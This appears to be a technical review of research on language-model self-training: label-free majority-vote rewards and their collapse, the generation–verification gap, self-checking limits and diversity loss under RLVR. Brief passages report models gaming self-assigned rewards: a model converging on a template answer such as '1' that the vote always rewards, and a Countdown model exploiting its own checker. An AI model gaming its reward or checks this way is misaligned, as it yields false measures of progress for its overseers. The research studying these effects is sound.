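A badly configured training run could produce a similar decline. He and colleagues therefore varied the main settings while training the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, with eight answers per problem and batches of 64 problems as the default. With majority voting, they found the following:

| Change to the default settings | Result |
|---|---|
| More random sampling | Later decline, lower peak |
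| Less random sampling | Unstable labels early on |
| 64 small updates per batch, not one | Collapse within 20 steps |
| 16 answers per problem | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 answers per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, noisier training |

More answers per problem make the vote more reliable, but they also push the model harder towards whichever answer wins. The KL result is limited evidence about penalties in general, because a coefficient of 0.005 is very weak. In the reweighting formula, a coefficient that small lets a single update multiply the odds of the favoured answer by up to e^200.

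The researchers then combined the settings that had helped most. The model lasted for about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, before it collapsed.

Different rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output produced very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy or high average log-probability produced repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. He et al. conclude that settings affect when collapse happens, but not whether it does. Some of their self-certainty runs are a partial exception, since they stayed stable throughout but improved little. The other results are good evidence that ordinary tuning won't easily prevent collapse, but most of the tuning used one small model and one dataset.

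### How problems affect one another

The same study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer that was already most likely. On the other three, the answer flipped between right and wrong. This is what sharpening predicts for problems that develop separately.

But training on one problem can also change the answers to others. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the model's most confident output was usually wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. All six copies learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. If training on each problem affected only that problem, the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote would be a ceiling for training by majority vote. Two models passed that ceiling in another test, which used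 a set of unlabelled competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a pass@1 of 68.1% on the problems it trained on, compared with 50.8% for a vote over 1,024 samples from the starting model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains such gains by looking at the whole batch. All the problems in a batch update the same parameters, and the researchers found that a problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many other wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

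Random errors show why. If each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε, its average becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)r

The constant ε cancels in GRPO's group-relative scores, leaving the correct update scaled down by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The signal grows in proportion to the number of problems in the batch, while random noise grows only with its square root, so a large batch averages out even frequent random errors. Errors that push the update in the same direction grow as fast as the signal, so they remain at any batch size.

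Wilson and colleagues measured this with the cosine between the updates that two rewards produce, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between updates from majority voting and from true answers was about 1 on five Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random also left the cosine at about 1, but flipping the same share according to response length cut it to 0.29. For self-certainty, adjusted for length, the cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models, because self-certainty favours confident answers on every problem.

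They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard held-out problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation in sampling would give.

This is the strongest argument for majority voting, but it covers only the early phase. After 20 steps, training on majority votes had raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers had raised it to 84.5%. The labelling errors were also adding up across steps slightly faster than random errors would. Shafayat and colleagues saw the decline begin well after step 20, although the batches in this experiment were 16 times as large as theirs.

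*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the later collapse to the same connections between problems. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the direction that the problems' updates had in common, and it returned when they added that direction back. This intervention is better evidence for the cause of collapse than a correlation would be. The collapse was also worse with more training problems and with higher entropy in the starting model. Forecasts from the model's initial state ranked the runs by risk of collapse, but they were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

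### Small datasets and test-time training

If collapse builds up across problems, training on fewer problems should be safer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO that ranged from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

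They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. The model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the starting model after 600 steps. With 512 problems, the divergence was about twice as large.

Shafayat and colleagues offer a complementary explanation. On a small dataset, the model's answers to each problem soon agree, and a problem no longer gives a training signal once all its answers match. A large dataset keeps introducing unfamiliar problems on which the answers differ, and the model can easily make them agree by giving the template answer.

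This makes the method suitable for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled test questions before giving its final answers. He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of a 2023 competition. Accuracy rose and then held steady, and it also improved on AIME 2024, which the model had not trained on. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 either. They also compared the trained model's vote with the untrained model's vote, which is a tougher baseline than single answers. The gain was noticeable but limited, and it was larger on larger test sets. Taking a vote over 32 answers from the untrained model may therefore give much of the benefit without any training.

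Some of the improvement does not come from picking right answers. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly every initial majority was wrong. The majority-vote labels soon matched none of the true answers, yet accuracy on two other competition sets still rose. Better formatting is one possible reason, since earlier work they cite attributes much of the early gain from confidence rewards to learning the expected output format. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. Most of the favourable results come from Qwen, so they may overstate what the vote contributes. In He and colleagues' experiments, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40.

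### Variants meant to last longer

Shafayat and colleagues generated all the labels once, with the starting model, and never updated them. This stabilised training on DAPO and performed about as well as the changing labels had at their best. A model that writes "1" every time no longer earns the maximum reward, because its votes can't alter the labels. However, the labels also can't improve, so they keep the starting model's mistakes.

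Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse over three passes, and accuracy came close to that from training on the full set with true answers. The researchers could pick this third without true answers by keeping the problems with the most lopsided votes. Part of the stability may come from a weak training signal, since the model's reward quickly reached about 0.9 and had little room to rise. The researchers don't rule out collapse with more training.

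Several newer methods change how the vote works. *Dual Consensus* (2026) uses a two-stage vote that can select an answer other than the most common one, and its labels were more accurate during training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 79.2% on 500 MATH problems, against 78.3% for ordinary majority voting, and 14.7% against 14.4% on AIME 2024. It roughly matched training on true answers. The improvements are small, and benchmark scores alone can't show that a method would keep working over thousands of training steps.

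*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes methods that intervene at other points. Co-Rewarding checks for agreement across related versions of a question and uses a slowly updated copy of the model for guidance. TTRL-Guard monitors the votes for signs that the correct answer is disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes fixed. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for this kind of monitoring. Most earlier fixes treat label errors as constant, although label quality changes during training. According to the survey, these safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

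*Co-RL* has different models label problems for one another. In its equations for two models and two possible answers, each model moves towards the right answer when the other's vote is more likely right than wrong. If one model favours the right answer and the other doesn't, both end up favouring the answer of the model with the more lopsided vote. If both favour the wrong answer, both get worse. A second model therefore helps only where its errors differ from the first's, as with the groups of models that Hodel and West trained on one another's text.

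### Collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues also use the timing of the collapse to indicate how much a model would benefit from training on true answers. A model whose confidence matches correctness should withstand majority-vote training for longer and should also benefit more from training on true answers. They define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of answers whose self-assigned reward agrees with the true one.

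Among seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on true answers. The timing of the collapse predicted this gain at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common alternative. Running all seven models until they collapsed took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs that this test is meant to replace.

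The paper describes the measure as needing no true answers. The training itself doesn't need them, but calculating reward accuracy does. In the fastest configuration, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between these two groups, and be less useful for choosing between two similar models.

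Finally, the researchers replaced confidence with an explicit check as the reward. They trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Each model wrote an expression, then judged in a separate prompt whether it followed the rules and hit the target, and this judgment determined the reward.

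Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checker. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. Both models did much better than when the reward was average log-probability. The instruction-tuned 1.7B model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version was more fragile, as training worked with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried.

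Countdown is an unusually favourable test, because the model can check an expression by working through a few sums.

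## Why improvement stops when a model checks its own work

Most tasks are harder to check than Countdown puzzles. A model that marks its own maths solutions accepts some wrong ones and rejects some right ones, and training on the accepted solutions can improve the model only as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones.

### The generation–verification gap

Song and colleagues measure what a check is worth with the generation–verification gap. Write J(p) for the average quality of model p's outputs, which on a maths test is its accuracy, and q for the distribution that results from reweighting those outputs by the check's scores. Then

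gap = J(q) − J(p)

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and gets four right. It checks its answers and accepts three of the four right ones and two of the six wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points. If the model had accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, accuracy would have stayed at 40% and the gap would have been zero.

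More generally, the gap equals the covariance between an answer's weight and its true quality, divided by the average weight. In the example, this is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the check gives wrong answers more weight than right ones, the gap is negative, and training on the weighted answers makes the model worse.

A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, however well it checks its work. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides each problem's gap by the room left for improvement and then averages over problems. Here the relative gap is 20/60, or one third.

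The model still has to learn to reproduce the accepted answers. If training brings its accuracy to within ε of the target's, then

J(pₜ₊₁) − J(pₜ) = gap + (J(pₜ₊₁) − J(q)) ≥ gap − ε

With a gap of 20 points and a training error of 3, the round raises accuracy by at least 17 points. By the same argument, the gain can't exceed the gap plus the training error. This upper limit explains a plateau, because once the gap is zero, a round can't change accuracy by more than the training error.

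### Measuring the gap round by round

Earlier studies mostly compared accuracy before and after training, which doesn't separate the quality of the check from the other effects of fine-tuning. Song and colleagues were the first to measure the gap separately in a controlled way. They sampled 128 answers to each problem from base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and had each model check each of its answers once. In their main test of repeated training, the model wrote a short justification and then judged the answer correct or incorrect.

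Before any training, that check gave the following results for Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 4.1 | 14.1% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.8 | 7.8% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 3.1 | 15.3% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 3.6 | 21.8% |

Even the favorable gaps are only a few points. The relative gap tends to grow with model size, while the absolute gap shows no clear trend. The smallest model has no gap, so it can't improve itself this way. Song and colleagues say much the same of Qwen-2 0.5B, but in their own results, some versions of a different check give that model gaps of 3 to 5 points.

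For the four models from 7B to 72B, the gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds of the loop, about equally fast at every size. On MATH, which is harder, this took about four rounds. The largest model started with the largest relative gap, but it didn't keep improving for longer than the smaller ones.

The type of check mattered. A cruder method skips the justification and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". With this check, the 7B model started with a larger gap, about 7 points, and nearly all of it disappeared in one round.

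Song and colleagues also spotted the false gain from answer formatting by measuring the gap separately. After the first round, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models had risen by more than the gap. They compared a strict scorer, which only counts answers in the required format, with a lenient one that looks for the answer anywhere. The scorers' results differed before training and agreed after one round. Comparing accuracy alone before and after training would have counted the extra gain as better maths.

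### How a check's mistakes become permanent

In the example with ten answers, the next few rounds depend on what kind of mistakes the check makes. If they are random, so that every right answer has a 3/4 chance of passing and every wrong one a 1/3 chance, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 9/4. If the check instead gives the same answer the same verdict every time, then after one round the model produces only answers that pass, and the check has nothing left to reject.

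| Round | Accuracy, random mistakes | Remaining gap | Accuracy, repeated mistakes | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20 | 40% | 20 |
| 1 | 60% | 17 | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 77% | 11 | 60% | 0 |
| 3 | 88% | 6 | 60% | 0 |

When mistakes are random, the gap closes because the model is running out of errors to fix. The gap also closes when mistakes repeat, but 40% of the answers are still wrong and the right answer that the check rejected no longer appears.

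Real models seem mostly to repeat their checking mistakes. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models check each answer 64 times, and the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers. Training also changes the checker, since the same model writes and checks the answers, but it uses answers the checker has already accepted.

This fits their explanation for why pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. When the model fails to recognise a rare right answer to a question, training removes that answer and the model settles on a wrong one.

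In a test on the 7B model, only the checker changed. Pass@k at large k didn't fall when the true answers were used as the check, but it still fell when the 72B model did the checking, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers. This is fairly good evidence that the loss comes from mistakes in the check rather than from repeated training alone. But the evidence comes from one small model on one dataset over a few rounds, and longer training on true rewards can also reduce diversity.

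A larger checker does help in a single round. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the size of the checker and shrank with the size of the model being checked, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. If the same holds as one model improves, each successful round of training makes its answers harder to check.

### Tasks where checking is no easier than answering

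Self-checking relies on recognising a good answer being easier than producing one. Song and colleagues looked for tasks where this fails, starting with trivia. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, but its gap (the accuracy gained from self-checking) was at most 0.3 points. No model they tested had a gap as large as one point, and many gaps were negative. They argue that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so looking at its answer again gives it no new information.

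Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that this explanation is too simple. They taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to models of two sizes from each of four open families. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, though their ability to produce it usually caught up after enough training. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the old ones but kept much of their ability to recognise them.

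Commercial models show a similar pattern. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If those rates applied to its own answers, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

Davidson and colleagues' results probably don't apply to a model that checks its own answers. The incorrect scores in their test were altered versions of the real ones, whereas a model's own wrong answers are ones it already finds likely, so they should pass the check more often. Davidson and colleagues also didn't test a self-improvement loop. They use "gap" for the difference between a model's ability to recognise facts and its ability to recall them, while Song and colleagues measured how much a model gains from checking its own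 answers. A model can therefore recognise facts that it can't recall and still gain almost nothing from marking its own trivia answers.

Two other results suggest that factual loops are difficult. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question. The models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a self-check wouldn't filter out the outdated fact. Giving GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models more room to reason also didn't meaningfully improve recall or checking overall.

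Among the base Qwen-2 models that Song and colleagues tested on 4×4 Sudoku, only the 72B model improved by filtering its own answers, even though checking a finished grid mostly means looking for repeated digits. Filtering raised its accuracy by 17 points from 8.8%, nearly tripling it, but slightly lowered the 7B model's accuracy. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, while Llama-3 70B became less accurate.

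Assuming that P and NP differ, the work of solving a sudoku grows faster with the size of the grid than the work of checking it, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular model can do the check. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw plenty of maths marking during pre-training and very little sudoku marking. For some problems, checking a solution may also take at least as much work as finding one, as *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out.

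### Predicting where the loop levels off

If the solver-verifier gap drives improvement, the whole training curve should be predictable from it. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to predict it with two equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*.

They measure ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to an answer. Uₛ is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer. Uᵥ is the uncertainty of a selected answer: the model writes 16, discards those that fail its own check and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. The solver–verifier gap is G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, and training changes the two quantities at the rates

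dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

where α is larger than β, so ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones. Subtracting the equations gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards b/k, which may be above zero. Each unit of gap that closes lowers Uₛ by α/(α − β), so the limit is

Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − (α/(α − β)) · (G(0) − b/k)

For example, suppose Uₛ starts at 100 and Uᵥ at 80, α is twice β, and b/k is 5. Improvement stops when the gap has narrowed from 20 to 5. By then, Uₛ has fallen by 30 to 70, and Uᵥ has fallen by 15 to 65. If the model starts out better at checking its work, meaning Uᵥ starts lower, the final Uₛ is also lower.

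Sun and colleagues trained four small Phi and Llama models for ten epochs, mostly on maths, and found that exponential curves fit the uncertainties closely. For Phi-4-mini, the curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation. This supports the equations less than it seems to, because they are assumed rather than derived from how networks learn, and an exponential with three adjustable parameters will fit most quantities that fall and then level off. Fitting the first few epochs and predicting the rest would be more convincing. Sun and colleagues suggest using the equations this way, but the fits they report use all ten epochs.

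The bigger problem is that the equations describe confidence rather than accuracy. In most runs the two rose together, and Phi-4-mini's accuracy went from 30% to 45% on the MATH problems it trained on. But when Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini trained on MATH, accuracy began to fall after several epochs while uncertainty kept falling. The loop picks the most confident answer that passes the check, so it can lower uncertainty by settling on a wrong answer, as loops that reward agreement can. Accuracy may therefore peak well before the model reaches the predicted limit on uncertainty.

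Sun and colleagues also tried to raise the limit by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was clearly more accurate than the models in training, this added 1.2 points to Phi-4-mini's final accuracy and 3.4 to Llama-3.2-3B's. On GSM8K, where self-training alone had brought both models close to DeepSeek-V3's level, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points. It made little difference whether the outside answers came early or late in training.

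### Combining several checks

The experiments suggest that once a model's gap reaches zero, the model can no longer improve using the particular check used to measure it. The model may still be able to learn from its own outputs, because the gap depends on the check as well as the model, and a different check might still separate right answers from wrong ones.

The simplest way to get a different check is to combine several. If the earlier example with ten answers had a second check with the same error rates, keeping only the answers that pass both would raise accuracy from 40% to 77%, provided the two checks make independent mistakes. If they make identical mistakes, accuracy would reach only 60%, the same as with one check.

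Song and colleagues tried this with three self-checks: the probability of the word "Correct", the written verdict, and a score from 1 to 10. The gaps in points on GSM8K were:

| Model | Word probability | Verdict | Score | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | −6.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −5.6 |

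Combining the checks helped in most models, including both Qwen-2 models here. But with Llama-3.1 8B the combination did worse than the best single check, and with Qwen-1.5 14B one bad check ruined the result. These gaps were also measured in a single round before training, so we can't tell from them whether a combined check would let a model keep improving for more rounds.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 checkers and gives the more accurate ones more weight. Without a full answer key, Weaver estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often the checkers agree. If two checkers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of answers. Working backwards, 68% agreement implies 80% accuracy, as long as both checkers are equally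 accurate and better than chance. Weaver solves a more general version of this problem for all pairs, using labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many answers are right.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four maths, science and general knowledge benchmarks, and each method selected one:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | about 68% |
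| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection (pass@100) | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues give 66.9% for self-verification, but their four benchmark scores average 68.2%. Either way, the model gained nothing from checking its own answers, even though its 100 answers nearly always included a right one. (They define the generation–verification gap as pass@100 minus the accuracy of the selected answers, so for them a small gap is good.)

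So a self-check can fail long before the model runs out of right answers. But Weaver's checkers are other models, many of them trained to score answers, and it selects answers without training the generator on them. Its method would also work badly if the checkers were 33 prompts to the same model, because copies that share mistakes often agree, and the calculation above would count that agreement as evidence of accuracy. Even with separate models, adding more checkers helped less and less because they tended to share biases on hard questions.

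### Spending more on checking

Another option is to run the same check many times. If a model has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it reads a proof, eight independent readings will all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 will all miss it less than once in a million. But if the model can't detect the flaw at all, repeating the check doesn't help. The near-constant verdicts of the larger Qwen models suggest that simple rechecking often fails for this reason. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise attributes the disappointing results of longer searches on hard or unfamiliar problems to failures of the verifier.

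In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) got much further by training the verifier as well as the generator. Their model writes proofs in ordinary language, which a formal proof checker can't check. When they asked a generator to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

They trained that verifier to match the scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 that mathematicians had given to proofs. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and still invent the flaws it reported, so they trained a second check, which they call meta-verification, to judge whether the reported flaws were real.

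The generator then trained on the verifier's scores, and its remaining mistakes became harder to find. To keep up, Shao and colleagues used extra computation to label the new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Meta-verification reviews every analysis that reports a flaw, and a majority of its verdicts decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough valid analyses support the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, it gets full marks. Unclear cases go to a person or out of the dataset.
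4. The verifier trains on the new labels.

In the last two iterations, this process replaced all human labelling. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with human experts grading the proofs. This is the best evidence here that checking can keep pace with an improving generator. However, the process started from human scores of both proofs and analyses, so the model didn't reopen the gap by itself.

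### Training the checker with reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, needed no human judgements of the feedback. They first had Qwen3-8B write a solution, then criticise and revise it for up to 20 rounds, without changing the model's weights. The scores the model gave itself kept rising while its accuracy stalled.

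A model that can't find a mistake unaided can often find it by comparing its attempt with a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan therefore showed one copy of the model the reference solution and trained a second copy to produce the same criticism without seeing it. They also rewarded the second copy for correct verdicts. On maths problems that the model had originally solved less than 20% of the time, accuracy at the end of the loop was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems it had failed in all 32 initial attempts, the trained checker roughly doubled accuracy, to 5.5%. The effect was larger on the hardest science questions, where the trained checker raised accuracy from 2.1% to 21.0%.

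They then returned to changing the generator's weights. They took a version of the model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning with true answers and trained it further with criticism between attempts. The reward depended only on whether the last attempt was right. On the easier of the two sets of maths problems, the model's first-attempt accuracy without a checker rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra training without criticism gave no improvement.

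Most of this gain didn't require the trained checker. Across both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the model trained with its own untrained criticism, and to 31.2% with the trained checker. So a self-check that is too weak to select answers reliably can still help a model past a plateau. This is probably because criticism leads the model to try solutions it would otherwise rarely sample, so training has new solutions to reinforce. The reward still came from an answer key, so the self-check only had to suggest what to try next, not decide which attempts were right.

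## Loss of diversity when the reward is correct

Song and colleagues saw no fall in pass@k at large k over a few rounds with ground-truth answers, but in longer runs of RLVR, models often lose variety even when every score is correct. A correct reward gives all right answers the same score, so it provides no incentive to keep producing the rarer ones.

### Why common right answers pull ahead

In the running example, exact filtering kept the ratio of algebra to geometry at four to one, but training by gradient steps doesn't preserve it.

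A language model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities: an output with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z). Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, raise or lower each logit according to the output's advantage A, which is its score minus the average score. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the size of the step for a simplified model in which every output has its own logit:

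Δz(y) = η · p(y) · A(y)

where η is the learning rate. Algebra and geometry have the same advantage, but the model samples algebra four times as often, so algebra's logit rises four times as fast. Applying this rule in small steps to the running example gives:

| Answers that are right | Algebra | Geometry | Ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 25% | 6.3% | 4 to 1 | 1.18 |
| 54% | 46% | 7.2% | 6 to 1 | 1.20 |
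| 74% | 68% | 6.2% | 11 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 86% | 3.9% | 22 to 1 | 0.56 |

In the last row, geometry has less probability than it started with, even though every geometric answer earned the full reward. It would have 18% if the ratio had stayed at four to one. An algorithm called natural policy gradient drops the factor p(y) and would preserve the ratio, but it takes too much computation for routine use on language models. In a real network, outputs also share parameters and each batch contains only a few samples, so chance can eliminate the rarer method sooner.

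For the same simplified model, Cui and colleagues show that one step changes the entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log p(y), p(y) · A(y) )

When likely outputs tend to score above average, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the example, the answer that is most likely at first is wrong, so entropy rises slightly before it falls. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier problems, where the model's most likely answer was more often right.

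GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

With five right answers out of 16, each right answer gets +1.48 and each wrong one −0.67. Groups with equal scores give no signal. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that n answers all score the same is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has probability p of answering a problem correctly, the chance that eight sampled answers are all right or all wrong is below 1% when p is 50%, 43% when p is 90%, and 92% when p is either 99% or 1%. Such groups give no training signal, so the signal comes mostly from problems of middling difficulty. Updates made for those problems can cause the model to lose a rare right answer to a hard one.

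### Five rounds with correct answers

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for these losses in three kinds of self-improvement loop. All three began with ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with the training set. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers per problem, which were marked right or wrong using an answer key. The first loop fine-tuned the model on its right answers. The second used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the right answer in a pair over the wrong one. The third alternated between the two methods.

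The researchers ran the loops for up to five rounds on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using commonsense questions, two sets of maths problems and simple programming tasks. Accuracy usually rose at first, then flattened or slipped after four or five rounds. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% after the initial fine-tuning to 68.9% with repeated fine-tuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the alternating loop. Gains on the programming tasks were smaller, between 0.4 and 4.6 points.

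Wu and colleagues then measured the variety of Mistral-7B's outputs by counting distinct word sequences, comparing the meanings of answers with a sentence-embedding model, and counting distinct equations in the maths solutions. Variety fell by every measure in all three loops, among right answers as well as wrong ones.

A later model's single most likely attempt solved some problems that the first model's did not. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of these problems, so the loop had mostly made existing solutions more likely. This is good evidence for maths and code, but much weaker for the commonsense questions, which have five options each, because 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

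To test whether the gains carried over to other problems, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on harder algebra. Accuracy fell with repeated fine-tuning and with the alternating loop, but rose with DPO. With all three methods, the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest algebra problems grew as a fraction of accuracy on the easiest. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO improved the model on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The wider relative gap doesn't establish that, because it could also appear if the model improved on both but proportionally more on the easy problems.

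Llama-2-70B, trained with the alternating loop, also lost variety, and its GSM8K accuracy declined after the fourth round, but its accuracy on the unfamiliar maths problems rose. Larger models may therefore still lose variety without the same loss of generalisation, though this was one run, using a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning.

### Trading entropy for accuracy

Reinforcement learning usually makes many small updates rather than a few large rounds, so researchers can follow entropy closely. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems that a program could check. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93%.

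They found that one curve fitted the runs closely:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is performance on held-out problems, H is the average next-token entropy on training problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. Suppose a is 20 points and b is 70. Accuracy is then about 16% when H is 1, 37% when H is 0.5 and 48% when H is 0.1. At H = 0 it reaches

R = b − a

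or 50%. The model has no randomness left to trade at that point, so the formula implies a ceiling.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to forecast the next 200. The average error was 0.9 points on maths and 1.2 on code. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm barely affected the curve's two constants, which varied smoothly with model size.

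The law applies under fairly narrow conditions, when developers don't control entropy with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Cui and colleagues don't call the relationship universal, and they note that studies using other models, or training data that the current model didn't write, found different entropy patterns. They attribute the ceiling to the way entropy falls during training rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

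A close fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. Entropy falls as accuracy rises, so a curve can link them even if something else drives both. Intervening on entropy is a better test. When Cui and colleagues did this, they saw no relationship between the entropy level they set and performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also treats the causal link as an open question, because earlier findings conflict.

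*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet finished with 61% and 71% accuracy on 500 MATH problems. Methods that kept more entropy didn't consistently score higher on accuracy or pass@64. Entropy therefore seems useful for forecasting an ordinary run but unreliable for comparing training methods.

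Low entropy may still cause problems that an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse accompanied worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right.

### Can RLVR solve problems the base model can't?

If RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained model given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and several others. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model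 led by about nine points at k = 128.

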